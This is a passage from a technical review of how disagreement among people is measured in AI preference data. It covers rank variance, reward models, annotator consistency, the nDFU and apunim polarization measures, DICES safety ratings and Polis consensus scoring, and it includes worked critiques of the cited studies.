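They compare the version with $\alpha=1$ to Esteban and Ray's polarization index, but this version is usually closer to rank variance. In the example with 15 options, the 5 percent minority produces a weighted divisiveness of 0.19 and a rank variance of 9.3, which is also 0.19 of the maximum of 49. Weighted divisiveness always matches rank variance as a share of its maximum when, for every alternative, the people who prefer *a* to that alternative also rank *a* higher on average than the people who don't. Each weighted gap is then one pair's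 contribution to the rank variance. A developer looking for strong minority objections should use the unweighted version and report how many people are on each side.

### Why triples are necessary

A response's position depends on how many others it beats. For three responses, the variance of that number has one part for each of the two comparisons involving *a*, plus a part that depends on whether the same people prefer *a* in both. Let $t$ be the share of people who rank *a* above both *b* and *c*. If both comparisons are tied, then

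$$\text{Var}(a)=\tfrac14+\tfrac14+2\left(t-\tfrac14\right)=2t$$

and the divisiveness of *a* is $4t$. In the mixed population $t$ is 1/3, and in the split population it is 1/2. The pair totals only show that $t$ is somewhere between 0 and 1/2. If it were 0, *a* would be everyone's second choice. The same three ties are therefore compatible with any rank variance from 0 to 1.

The missing number, $t$, is the share of people who would pick *a* from all three responses. Ouaguenouni and colleagues define a plurality matrix, which records how often each option comes first in every set of two or more options. They prove that computing rank variance and divisiveness requires the shares from sets of three but never from larger sets, however many options there are.

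Triples can still miss differences between populations. Suppose 100 people rank five responses, and 20 of them put *a* in each position. In another population, 15 people put *a* first, 35 second, 5 third, 25 fourth and 20 last. If the other responses are in random order, the two populations have the same shares for every pair and every triple. The rank variance and divisiveness of *a* are both 2 in each population. But the second distribution has peaks at second and fourth place, with only 5 people between them, and it takes sets of four to detect the difference. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for every set size, there are populations that match on all sets up to that size and differ on larger ones. When there are only a few responses, it is simpler to collect complete rankings and look at the distribution.

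### When pairs are enough

Pair totals are sufficient if the researcher can assume enough about how people form their preferences. Ouaguenouni and colleagues consider two common assumptions.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to complete rankings. Each option has a strength. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to its strength, then picks a second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. If every pair is tied, all the strengths must be equal, so $t$ is 1/3, which under this model means the population is mixed.

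Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, such as from cautious to permissive, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the order along the line is *a*, *b*, *c*, nobody ranks *b* last. The share who put *b* first is then the share who prefer *b* to *c* minus the share who prefer *a* to *b*, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Half must therefore put *a* first and half *c*, so single-peaked preferences in this order imply the split population. If *a* were in the middle instead, by the same calculation everyone would rank it second.

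The pair totals are identical in all three cases, so the assumption alone determines the result. An analyst who fits a Plackett–Luce model to choices from the split population will find no camps, and a large sample won't reveal the mistake. Ouaguenouni and colleagues point out that people seldom know the order of the options along the line in advance. Complete rankings from a modest sample would help test the assumptions. If *b* were in the middle of the line, for example, hardly anyone would rank it last.

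### How to collect information about triples

The most direct method is to show people three responses and ask which is best. Ouaguenouni and colleagues study two protocols that use only pairwise choices. In both, each person receives a random set of options.

- **Chain.** The person compares two options, then compares the winner with a third, and continues until the set is finished. A chain of three takes two comparisons and reveals the person's favourite.
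- **Ranking.** The person makes enough comparisons to put the whole set in order. This takes more effort but reveals the favourite in every smaller set as well.

The table shows what their formulas require for ten responses if a researcher wants 95 percent confidence that every triple share is within 5 percentage points of its true value.

| Task for each person | Comparisons per person | People needed | Total comparisons |
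|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 2 | 230,000 | 460,000 |
| Ranking of five | about 7 | 23,000 | 160,000 |
| Ranking of all ten | about 22 | 1,900 | 42,000 |

These are cautious upper limits because they guarantee the accuracy of all 360 shares at once. For a single set of three responses, fewer than 1,000 people would be enough. Chains suit a platform with many users who will each answer a question or two. For a small panel of paid annotators, rankings are a better fit.

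Counting every preference that a chain of comparisons implies can bias estimates of how many people prefer one response to another. Suppose half the people rank three responses *acb* and half rank them *bca*, so that *a* and *c* are tied. People whose favourite is *a* always reveal that they prefer *a* to *c*, whatever the order of the comparisons, because *a* wins the chain. People whose favourite is *b* reveal that they prefer *c* to *a* only if the chain starts with that pair, which occurs a third of the time. An analyst who counted every implied preference would therefore estimate that 25 percent of people prefer *c* to *a*, when the true figure is 50 percent.

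The calculations also assume that people answer truthfully and without error, and that every comparison takes the same effort. Comparing long AI responses is slow, and someone ranking ten of them may become careless near the end. Careless answers make a population look mixed, so the method that needs the fewest people could also hide a real split.

### What this means for reward models

The limit applies to pair totals pooled across people, but several choices by the same person can reveal more if the records show who made them. Suppose everyone compares *a* with *b* and then *a* with *c*. A third of people in the mixed population choose *a* both times, compared with half in the split population. An anonymous code for each annotator is enough to calculate these shares. If each person's choices can't be linked, or each person makes only one comparison, the two populations produce the same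 data however many people take part.

A standard reward model fitted to either population will give all three responses the same score. This is a fair summary of the mixed population, but in the split population it equates *b*, everyone's second choice, with *a* and *c*, which are each the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind would not correct this.

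Methods that look for hidden types of rater face the same limit. If each person makes a single choice between two responses, a model with two opposed types fits the data exactly as well as a model with six types, or one in which everybody chooses at random. These methods can find the types only if the data show which choices came from the same rater, or if the researcher makes assumptions about what the types look like. Gopinadh and colleagues could cluster the raters in their simulation because they had each rater's choices linked together, but many real preference datasets don't record those links.

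Comparing each person's choices across prompts can also help reveal disagreement, if people's differences are stable. For example, someone who prefers the shorter response on 20 prompts will probably prefer it on the next one. Disagreement about a single subject may not show up in choices about other subjects, so developers who want to detect it need several choices from each person about that subject.

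A developer who models the differences between raters still has to decide what to do about them. Chua and colleagues note that existing methods for diverse preferences, such as MaxMin-RLHF and personalized RLHF, change the training objective or model differences between users, but can end up selecting a single response for each prompt. They argue that developers should preserve the whole set of acceptable responses.

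### Forced choice and acceptability judgments

Even complete rankings don't show which responses a person would accept. In the split population, half the people rank the responses *abc* and the other half *cba*. The table shows how many people would accept each response, depending on how many of their top-ranked responses they find acceptable.

| Responses each person accepts | Accept *a* | Accept *b* | Accept *c* |
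|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| First and second choices | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rankings and pairwise choices are the same in every row. In the first row, *b* is a compromise that nobody wants, and in the second it is the only response that everyone accepts. In the third, the camps disagree about which response is best but would be content with any of them.

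A forced choice hides these differences because it records a winner and a loser even when both responses are acceptable. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice may therefore produce the apparent agreement that reward models assume. Acceptability judgments, in turn, can hide opposed rankings. In the third row, they would show only unanimous approval. A developer who wants both kinds of information can ask people to rank the responses and mark the lowest one they would accept.

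In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, at least two responses each had support from two or more of the three raters on 79 percent of the prompts, about as often as expected by chance. Across 321 sets of three judgments, participants accepted all three responses in 85 sets, two in 140, one in 90 and none in six. If they had accepted each response independently at the overall rate of 65 percent, the expected numbers would be 88, 142, 77 and 14. Participants were often willing to accept several responses, but these results provide little information about which responses they tended to accept together.

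The study also had no forced-choice condition. Chua and colleagues determined the single winner for each prompt from the acceptability votes, and 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place. They report that choosing one winner discards 80 percent of the acceptances for the response in the third position, but that figure depends partly on how they broke the ties. To learn how forced choice affects people's answers, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to choose one response and others to judge each response separately.

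Chua and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people judge responses from different cultural or historical points of view. Their best support is the written reasons that participants gave. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about corporate norms. Two also accepted an answer that weighed national identity against workplace communication, because it explained the tension between them. However, these are a few selected examples. Meeting the majority threshold is better evidence of tolerance than of division, because if at least two of three people accept each of two responses, at least one person must have accepted both.

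Chua and colleagues checked whether participants who accepted many responses were careless by testing whether these participants agreed less often with the majority. The correlation was −0.09, which the researchers treat as no detectable relationship. With 20 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.37, so the data can't rule out a moderate relationship.

### What three raters cannot establish

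Three raters can show that more than one response is acceptable to somebody, but they provide little information about how many people in the wider population would accept each one. If 40 percent of people would accept a response, there is a 35 percent chance that at least two of the three raters will accept it, and if 60 percent would, there is a 35 percent chance that at most one will. Even when only half the population would accept a response, all three raters will accept it one time in eight.

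Three raters are also too few to show what kind of disagreement exists. If two accept a response and one rejects it, the third may have made a mistake, hold an unusual view or belong to a large group that would also reject it. Chua and colleagues assigned raters at random without balancing their backgrounds, so the people judging a prompt about a particular region or ethnic group may have had no connection with it. They think this probably made them undercount the prompts with several widely acceptable responses. It could also have made them overcount, if raters unfamiliar with an issue accepted answers that people affected by it would reject.

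With more voters, researchers can separate agreement, diversity and polarization in acceptability judgments as they do in rankings. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) measured all three in real elections where people could approve of several options. Most elections had very low polarization, and diversity was on average much higher than agreement. In votes on how to spend public budgets, agreement and polarization were both usually low. Those voters were choosing among local projects, so the result may not hold for AI responses, but it is a reason not to assume that low agreement means two opposed camps.

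## Annotators: separating noise from differences between groups

When two of three annotators accept a response and one rejects it, recruiting more annotators would show how common rejection is but not why people reject the response. The developer needs to know why, because they should correct an accidental click but not a rejection that reflects a conflict of values. The table lists four sources of disagreement and the answers each would usually lead to if the developer asked the same people again.

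| Source of disagreement | Same question again | Question reworded or clarified |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as a wrong click | The person usually corrects it | The person usually corrects it |
| An ambiguous item | Often the same answer, if the person reads it the same way | Clearer wording reduces the disagreement |
| No settled preference | The answer often changes | The answer often depends on the wording |
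| A stable difference in values | The same answer | The same answer |

### Whether the answers are preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training on human feedback assumes that people have a preference about each response, that the annotation task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the right result when annotators disagree.
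2. Research on diverse preferences questions only the last assumption. It looks for better ways to represent disagreement but takes for granted that the answers are preferences.
3. Decades of survey research show that people often answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or understand the same question differently.
4. These problems are most common with unfamiliar and value-laden questions, which matter most for AI alignment.
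5. Combining such answers more carefully therefore can't recover values that the annotators never had or the task never measured.

The third step has strong support. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. It is less clear how far this applies to AI responses because, as they acknowledge, comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract policy question. The paper's most striking examples don't support the fourth step, because they involve greetings and simple factual questions rather than contested values.

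### Asking the same question twice

If 75 percent of annotators choose response X over response Y, the pooled choices can't show whether three-quarters firmly prefer X and the rest firmly prefer Y, or whether all of them waver. Asking the same annotators to compare the responses again would help distinguish these cases. Nobody would switch if their preferences were firm, but if each annotator independently chose X three-quarters of the time in both rounds, 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5 percent would switch on average.

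If $c$ is the share of people who change their answer and $p$ is the share who choose X in each round, the stable share of the variance is

$$1-\frac{c}{2p(1-p)}$$

This has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, but it compares two answers from the same person with two answers from different people. The result is 1 when nobody changes their answer, and 0 when a person's two answers are no more alike than answers from two different people. In the small study mentioned earlier, ten participants made the same choice again 68 percent of the time after three days. If people split evenly on each comparison, the stable share would be 1 − 0.32/0.5, or 36 percent.

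A high stable share doesn't prove that people hold different values. Two annotators may disagree consistently because one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency tests can't detect this, and suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran their repeat test on PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had scored near-identical material, and in 136 of them (20 percent) the scores were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a correct answer about burying a geocache a score of 89 and then 15.

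The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to errors in doing the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These figures don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers defined the first category as content that gives people no plausible basis for a preference, so every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you fell into it.

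Context could explain some of the changes. An annotator who saw the greeting once next to a better reply and once next to a worse one could reasonably give it different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to believe because 80 percent of the pairs were less than 15 points apart. The remaining pairs would have to average at least 59 points, but the 44 exact repeats averaged only 35. The individual examples are better evidence than this average that some scores are unstable.

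### Rewording the question

For the second test, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. They compared each annotator's two harm ratings for a pair, which gave 281 comparisons. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

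This doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording. Someone might read the second request as an engineering question, and for that person the prompts would differ in meaning. In another pair, one prompt asked how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting it, while the other came from someone studying penetration testing and left out that condition.

PluriHarms also contains no exact repeats, so some of the 17 percent might have given ratings just as far apart if they had seen the same prompt twice. A better test would randomly assign some annotators to see the same wording again and others to see new wording. Any extra inconsistency in the second group would then be due to the wording. A basic check would need only a few dozen repeated items, so the objection that such tests cost too much mostly does not hold.

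### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments and doesn't simply cancel out.

Another explanation is that strict annotators can look consistent merely because of how they use the scale. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room for large gaps between ratings, and one who gave every prompt 100 without reading it would score perfectly for consistency. Removing the inconsistent annotators may therefore favour strict ones, and the changed verdicts don't show that the new majority is closer to what people think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering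 would improve a reward model.

They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. This helps with comparisons between groups, because if one group had been much more careless than another, a difference in their ratings might have been only a difference in noise.

### Modelling slips and group differences together

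Most preference datasets contain no repeated questions. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to separate noise from group differences without repeated questions. Its statistical model extends an older one, MACE, which assumes that each item has a single correct label and estimates how often each annotator gives it. NUTMEG allows a different correct label for each group.

The model assumes that annotator $j$ gives their group's label with probability $\theta_j$, the annotator's competence. Otherwise the annotator "spams", answering from a personal pattern unrelated to the item. The model estimates the labels and competence rates together by finding values that make the observed answers likely.

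Suppose every annotator has a competence of 0.8, meaning that they know their group's label with probability 0.8 and otherwise choose "safe" or "unsafe" at random. Each annotator then gives their group's label 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that, before anyone annotates a response, the minority's label is equally likely to be "safe" or "unsafe". If one member of the minority calls the response unsafe, the chance that "unsafe" is the minority's label is 90 percent. If two members call it unsafe, the chance rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. If the two disagree, the chance is 50 percent.

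Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20 percent of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the two groups had different correct labels. As that share grew, majority voting and four other standard methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE can misclassify minority annotators as careless because they often disagree with the majority.

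In the simulation, about a third of the items have no minority annotator, even with five annotators per item (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For these items, NUTMEG estimates the minority's label by averaging its estimated labels on other items that the majority labeled the same way. This average reflects how the minority usually labels such items, which may differ from how it would label the specific item.

NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between the groups when it was rare. A developer could therefore find conflicts between groups that mostly agree.

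A more basic limitation is that the model assumes all members of a group would give the same label if they never spammed. The simulated annotators followed this rule, so the test doesn't show what happens when it fails. Suppose 70 percent of older annotators sincerely consider a response unsafe and 30 percent consider it safe. The model can only treat the 30 percent's labels as spam, and it will give low competence scores to people who often disagree with others in their group. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups probably vary more than their model allows.

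### nDFU, a measure of a second peak

*Distance from Unimodality for the Assessment of Opinion Polarization* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2022) proposes a measure that doesn't require dividing annotators into groups. The measure is based on the largest rise in frequency from one answer to the next, moving outward from the most common answer in both directions. Dividing this rise by the frequency of the most common answer gives the normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU). When the second peak is a single answer, separated from the first peak by at least one answer that nobody chose, nDFU is the frequency of the second peak divided by that of the first.

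| Number of people at ratings 1 to 5 | Largest rise | nDFU |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 (B) | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 (C) | 50 | 1 |
| 90, 0, 0, 0, 10 (D) | 10 | 0.11 |
| 50, 0, 50, 0, 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40, 5, 10, 20, 25 | 10 | 0.25 |

nDFU separates an even spread from a split, and gives a low score when one camp is small. But it ignores distance, so a split between 1 and 3 scores as high as a split between 1 and 5. A gradual second peak gets a low score too, as in the last row, because only the largest single step counts. On a yes/no question nDFU is always zero, since there is no answer between the two where a dip could appear.

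Small samples create peaks that don't exist in the population. If three annotators come from a population spread evenly over five ratings, their nDFU averages 0.48, although the population's nDFU is zero. Three annotators who answer 1, 2 and 5 get the maximum score of 1.

### How apunim attributes polarization to groups

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) use nDFU to find out whether polarization is related to annotators' gender, ethnicity or other traits. Their measure, apunim, compares each group with random groups of the same size:

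1. Select the items on which all the annotators together are polarized. Their study used a minimum nDFU of 0.2.
2. Calculate nDFU among the group's members on each item and average the results. This is $P_{\text{group}}$.
3. Shuffle the annotators into random groups of the same sizes, calculate nDFU in the same way, and average over many shuffles. This is $P_{\text{random}}$.
4. Calculate

$$\text{apunim}=\frac{P_{\text{group}}-P_{\text{random}}}{1-P_{\text{random}}}$$

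5. Compare the result with the values that the random groups produce, to judge whether it could have arisen by chance.

Using random groups of the same size is a good way to deal with false peaks, because they affect both averages.

By this formula, a group with a negative value is less polarized internally than a random group of annotators, and one with a positive value is more polarized. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret the signs the other way round. They say, for example, that African American annotators with a value of 0.3 probably disagree with white annotators. Their software's *Module Documentation* similarly describes a positive value as increased polarization due to group differences.

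An example in *Usage Examples*, another page of the documentation, shows that the software follows the formula. Two groups of three people rate two comments. Members of each group almost agree with one another, but one group gives low ratings and the other gives high ones. The results for the two comments are −1.35 and −1.78, whereas both would be positive if positive values indicated opposed groups.

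These numbers follow from the formula. Every group in the example has an nDFU of zero on both comments, so the result depends only on the random groups. The average nDFU over every possible group of three is 0.65, which gives a score of −0.65/0.35, or about −1.86. The software samples only some of the possible groups, so its averages differ slightly. Both groups have the same expected score, so the difference between −1.35 and −1.78 should come entirely from the random shuffles.

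The example also contradicts the paper's claim that apunim runs from −1 to 1. Apunim has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. The table shows approximate values for two ways 50 younger and 50 older people might rate a response.

| Ratings | nDFU, younger | nDFU, older | nDFU, random groups | apunim, younger | apunim, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger all choose 1, older all choose 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | −6 | −6 |
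| Younger all choose 3, older split between 1 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | −1.3 | 1 |

When two groups are each united but opposed to each other, both values are negative. When one value is negative and the other positive, one group is more divided than the other, but both may still favour the same answer. The size of the score also depends on the number of annotators. With 500 people in each group instead of 50, the values in the first row would be nearly −20, because larger random groups come closer to an even split. A score from a dataset with 100 annotators per item is therefore not comparable to one from a dataset with five.

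### Results from four datasets

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied apunim to two datasets of online comments, Kumar and Sap, and to two sets of chatbot conversations from the DICES project. For DICES they used only the ratings of racial bias. The table gives their statistically significant results for gender and ethnicity, with the signs interpreted according to the formula.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | More divided than random groups | More united than random groups |
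|---|---|---|---|
| Sap (hate speech) | 5–6 | Men 0.09, White 0.14 | Women −0.18, Black −0.30 |
| Kumar (toxicity) | 5 | Men 0.03 | Women −0.03, White −0.04 |
| DICES-990 | About 70 | Men 0.03, Black 0.09, other ethnicities 0.08 | Women −0.02, White −0.12, Latino −0.13 |
| DICES-350 | 123 | Asian 0.07 | Black −0.04 |

They conclude that gender and race consistently explain polarization. In each of the first three datasets, women agreed with one another more than random groups did and men agreed less, though the effects are very small in two of them. If random groups had an average nDFU of 0.50, a value of −0.03 would put the women's average at about 0.485.

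Each dataset has at least one significant value for ethnicity, but the results are otherwise inconsistent. Black annotators were more united than random groups in Sap and DICES-350 but more divided in DICES-990, and the value for White annotators also changed sign between datasets. Since the DICES-990 raters came from India and the United States, differences between ethnic groups there may partly reflect differences between countries.

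Some results depend on the analysis. In another version of the paper's tables, the pattern for men and women in Sap remains, but the value for White annotators falls from 0.14 to almost zero and there is no value for Black annotators. Gender is no longer significant in Kumar.

Reading the signs correctly also reverses some of the paper's conclusions. In Kumar, apunim was −0.08 for annotators who said religion was not important to them and 0.05 for those who said it was very important. By the formula, the very religious annotators were more divided than random groups and the nonreligious annotators less so, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that very religious annotators agree among themselves.

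The significance test is also unclear. The published algorithm uses a t-test to compare the observed value with the average of the values from random shuffles. If the test used the standard error of that average instead of the spread of the shuffled values, then with 100 shuffles the difference needed for significance would be about ten times too small. The documentation's example gives p-values of 0.11 and 0.13 for two clearly opposed groups, which suggests that the current software doesn't have this error, but the published results came from an older release.

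### "Inherent" polarization and the number of annotators

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say that some polarization is inherent, meaning that no known or hidden grouping can explain it. They measure it as the lowest nDFU among all subsets of three or more annotators.

This minimum falls almost automatically as annotators are added, because a larger pool makes it easier to find three who agree. On a five-point scale, it is always zero with seven or more annotators, because some three of them must give answers with a single peak. A pool with no such three can contain at most six people, two each at 1, 3 and 5. Even distribution C, with 50 people at each end, has no inherent polarization by this definition. A positive value in a dataset with five annotators per comment may therefore reflect the number of annotators more than the comment.

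They also tested how many annotators apunim needs by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from each item's annotators and measuring how much the polarization estimate varied. The variation fell quickly at first, but adding annotators beyond about 20 reduced it only slightly more. Only the DICES datasets have that many annotators per item, so the evidence for this figure comes from chatbot conversations that were mostly not polarized.

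A stable estimate can still be biased, and 20 annotators per item may include very few from a small group. A group that makes up a tenth of the pool will have two members per item on average. A developer who wants to study that group should set a minimum number of annotators from it.

### Safety ratings from DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe one of the best sources for studying differences between groups of annotators. The dataset consists of conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, answering "No", "Yes" or "Unsure". The researchers aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Because everyone rated every conversation, a difference between groups can't arise from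 one group having seen worse conversations.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for what they judged to be poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

The apunim analysis seems to have kept the 19 rejected raters. It used 38,499 ratings, which is 313 conversations multiplied by 123 raters. Comparing the numbers in each group suggests that the rejected raters included six of the 29 Black raters and five of the 26 Asian raters, but none of the 22 Latino raters. Black and Asian raters were the only ethnic groups with significant results in DICES-350, so the analysis should be repeated without the rejected raters.

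Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within each ethnic group and found that the ranking of groups depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, by both the share who chose the most popular answer and how concentrated the answers were. The rankings can differ because inter-rater reliability, like kappa and alpha, depends on more than how often people agree.

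Small samples tend to exaggerate the share choosing the most popular answer, so the low agreement among the 13 multiracial raters is unlikely to come from that bias. But the category combines people of very different backgrounds. These results don't show whether one group considers the conversations more unsafe than another does, because two groups can have the same level of internal agreement while giving opposite answers.

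### How well demographics predict ratings

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found large differences between groups in whether annotators judged tweets to be sexist. A Black annotator's odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times a White annotator's, and a Latino annotator's odds were 0.46 times a White annotator's. If half of the White annotators called a particular tweet sexist, about 85 percent of Black and 32 percent of Latino annotators would.

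Annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in the comparison region. If the effects of race and region simply multiply, a Black annotator from Africa would have 0.33 times the odds (5.5 × 0.06) of a White annotator in the comparison region, so these figures don't show that Black annotators as a whole are stricter.

The same study attributes 92 percent of the variance to differences between tweets and 8 percent to demographics and everything else. This is consistent with the large odds ratios because most of the variance comes from the contrast between tweets that are plainly sexist and tweets that plainly are not. Nearly everyone agrees on those tweets whatever their background, so the group difference is concentrated in borderline tweets. If the study used the standard formula for yes/no answers, an odds ratio of 5.5 would raise the share of all tweets called sexist from 50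 percent to only about 60 percent.

Even on a borderline tweet, most of the disagreement would be within groups. With equal numbers of Black and White annotators and approval rates for the label "sexist" of 85 and 50 percent, about 14 percent of the disagreement would be between the two groups and 86 percent among annotators of the same ethnicity.

Other studies find that the relevant traits vary with the material. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), a model learned a numerical position for each annotator, placing people who gave similar labels closer together. For hate speech, white and nonwhite annotators formed distinct regions, and income groups partly separated. For toxic comments, the clearest patterns involved education and the importance of religion. Such a map can suggest which traits to examine, but it doesn't show how much knowing a trait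 would improve predictions of ratings.

The traits that datasets record also limit comparisons between them. All the datasets examined in *Who and What?* (2026) record gender and age, but only some record race or education, and only one records moral values. Researchers therefore can't use most of these datasets to measure how much of annotators' disagreement their moral values explain.

A model's success at predicting ratings from demographics can also be misleading. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some earlier studies found that adding demographics improved on predictions from the text alone, but didn't compare the results with predictions from the text and an anonymous code for each annotator. A combination of many traits can work like such a code. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic categories make 30 combinations, so the 104 raters in DICES-350 average only three or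 four per combination. Adding a few more traits would give almost every rater a unique profile. A model could then learn that one person is strict and appear to have learned something about that person's demographic group.

Testing the model on annotators whose ratings it has never seen would show whether traits capture real group differences or only identify individuals. The traits should still improve predictions for these annotators only if they capture group differences. When an annotator's earlier ratings are available, they also show how that person differs from others in the same group. A developer therefore has good reason to recruit annotators from different groups, but shouldn't assume that a new annotator will share their group's average view.

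## Users, stakeholders and AI developers: disagreement over how AI should behave

Annotators usually judge one response at a time. Developers and researchers have also asked users and other stakeholders what rules an AI model should follow, such as whether it should take sides on political questions. Two of these consultations used Polis, an open-source website that groups people by how they vote on statements and looks for statements that every group supports.

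### How Polis scores a statement

Participants in a Polis consultation write short statements and vote on one another's by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns these votes into camps and scores:

1. It records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a person didn't see a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
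2. Principal components analysis reduces each person's votes to two coordinates, which places people who voted alike close together on a map. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes toward the centre, so the software moves them back outward.
3. k-means divides the people on the map into two to five camps, which Polis calls opinion groups. The software picks the number that separates them best.
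4. For each camp, the software estimates the share who approve of a statement as $(1+a)/(2+n)$, where $n$ members of the camp voted on it and $a$ of them agreed.
5. It multiplies the estimates for all the camps.

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only one member of a camp has voted on a statement and that person agreed, the estimate is 67 percent instead of 100. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

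Small and colleagues call the product "group-aware consensus". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses the term "group informed consensus" and links it to bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people in different groups approve of.

Suppose Polis finds one camp of 900 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on three statements. The table leaves out smoothing, which would raise the first product only from 0.09 to 0.097. The last two columns show measures from *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which ranks responses by the lowest approval in any group and treats the gap between the highest and lowest group approval as polarization.

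| Approval among the 900 | Approval among the 100 | Overall approval | Product | Lowest approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 | 10% | 80 points |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 30% | 0 |

The product is higher for statements with support in every camp, and the sizes of the camps don't affect it. It therefore ranks the second statement far above the first, although 820 people approve of the first and only 600 of the second. Members of the large camp could reasonably object that 100 people have blocked a rule that most participants wanted. Members of the small camp could reply that a rule for a system everyone uses shouldn't depend on which camp is larger.

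The first statement splits the camps and the third is unpopular in both, but they have the same low product. A low product therefore doesn't show that a statement divides people, and finding divisive statements also requires checking the gap between the camps.

The score also protects only the minorities that the clustering finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people reject a statement because it ignores people with disabilities, and everyone else approves. If the 50 are spread evenly over two camps, approval is 95 percent in each and the product is 0.90. If they formed a separate camp, the product would be about 0.02. As shown earlier, k-means always returns camps, even when opinion is evenly spread, so the camps that can block a statement may be artificial.

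Multiplying approval rates across camps gives lower scores when there are more camps. A statement with 80 percent approval in every camp scores 0.64 with two camps and 0.33 with five, so scores aren't comparable between consultations with different numbers of camps. Using the lowest approval rate in any camp as the score avoids this problem but exaggerates division when each camp has few participants. If ten camps all had a true approval rate of 80 percent and ten people were sampled from each, the lowest observed rate would average about 59 percent.

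In *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence*, Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre argue more broadly that most polarization measures are unsafe as targets, because the surest way to minimize them is to remove all differences of opinion. The Polis score similarly reaches its maximum only when everyone agrees. Thorburn and colleagues propose measuring how strongly people's attributes depend on one another. Their index, sortedness, is 0 when knowing one attribute doesn't help predict another and 1 when the dependence is as strong as it can be. If the two attributes are a person's camp and vote, sortedness is 0.45 for the first statement in the table and 0 for the other two, so it separates the divisive statement from the unpopular one. But when the camps are derived from the same votes, some dependence is inevitable.

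### Agreement depends on the wording

In 2015, a public consultation in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether and how Uber should operate there. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants formed one camp in favour of Uber and one against. The first of the two map coordinates accounted for 22 percent of the variance in votes, and the second for 6.2 percent. Yet both camps supported liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation and better taxi services.

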